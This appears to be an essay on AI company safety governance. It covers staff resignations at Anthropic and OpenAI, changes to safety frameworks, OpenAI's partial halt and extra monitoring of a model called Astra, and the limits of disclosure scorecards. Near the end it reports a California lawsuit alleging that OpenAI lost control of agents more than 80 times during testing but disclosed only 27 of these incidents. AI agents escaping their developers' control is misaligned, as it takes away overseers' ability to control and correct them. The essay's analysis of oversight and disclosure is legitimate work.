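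Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger therefore shares much of Coxon's worry about the future, but his assessment doesn't settle whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly now.

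David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. People who resign in protest aren't typical of the staff, and outsiders can't check a claim about culture the way they can check whether a document is missing. But Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw to judge whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

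### How far the companies' defence holds

Companies can fairly argue that frameworks have to change as knowledge does. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when no model could have attacked another company by itself. A company that kept to the original text could follow every rule and still miss the newest danger. For this reason, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe what a framework contains.

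OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 supports this argument. Its framework says the company will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it allowed work on the model to continue only where it met stricter security requirements, and reported that a significant number of tasks were still on hold. It also introduced monitoring that went beyond the framework. Some of Astra's training continued, which a strict reader could object to, but the promise evidently influenced what the company did and considerably disrupted its work.

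The argument is weaker when a company loosens a rule just as the rule becomes inconvenient, or reinterprets it once a model is ready. OpenAI published its narrower reading of the misalignment requirement in the same document that announced GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies could make such changes more credible by publishing them, with reasons, before they know which model will benefit. They could also give up some control over the rules. Gallagher points out that in accounting, an independent board writes the standards auditors use to check a company's books.

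Critics are largely right that scorecards reward disclosure more than safety. Wang and colleagues counted published evidence, Moreno and Aaronson counted words, and the Cambridge team counted documents. A careless company that publishes a lot could outscore a careful one that publishes little on all three measures, so customers can't use the scores to judge which product is safer.

Better information would not necessarily improve the companies' scores, though. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The two numbers may use different definitions, and no court has tested the allegation. OpenAI told Boone that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to deal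 with the problem. If California is right, a scorecard based on public documents would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents and made OpenAI look better than it was.

Companies have good reason to keep some things confidential, such as how they protect their weights, and embedded assessors can check some of these instead. But many of the details they leave out would be of no use to an attacker. OpenAI could say whether Astra is in the first, second or third tier for loss of control without revealing how it tested the model.
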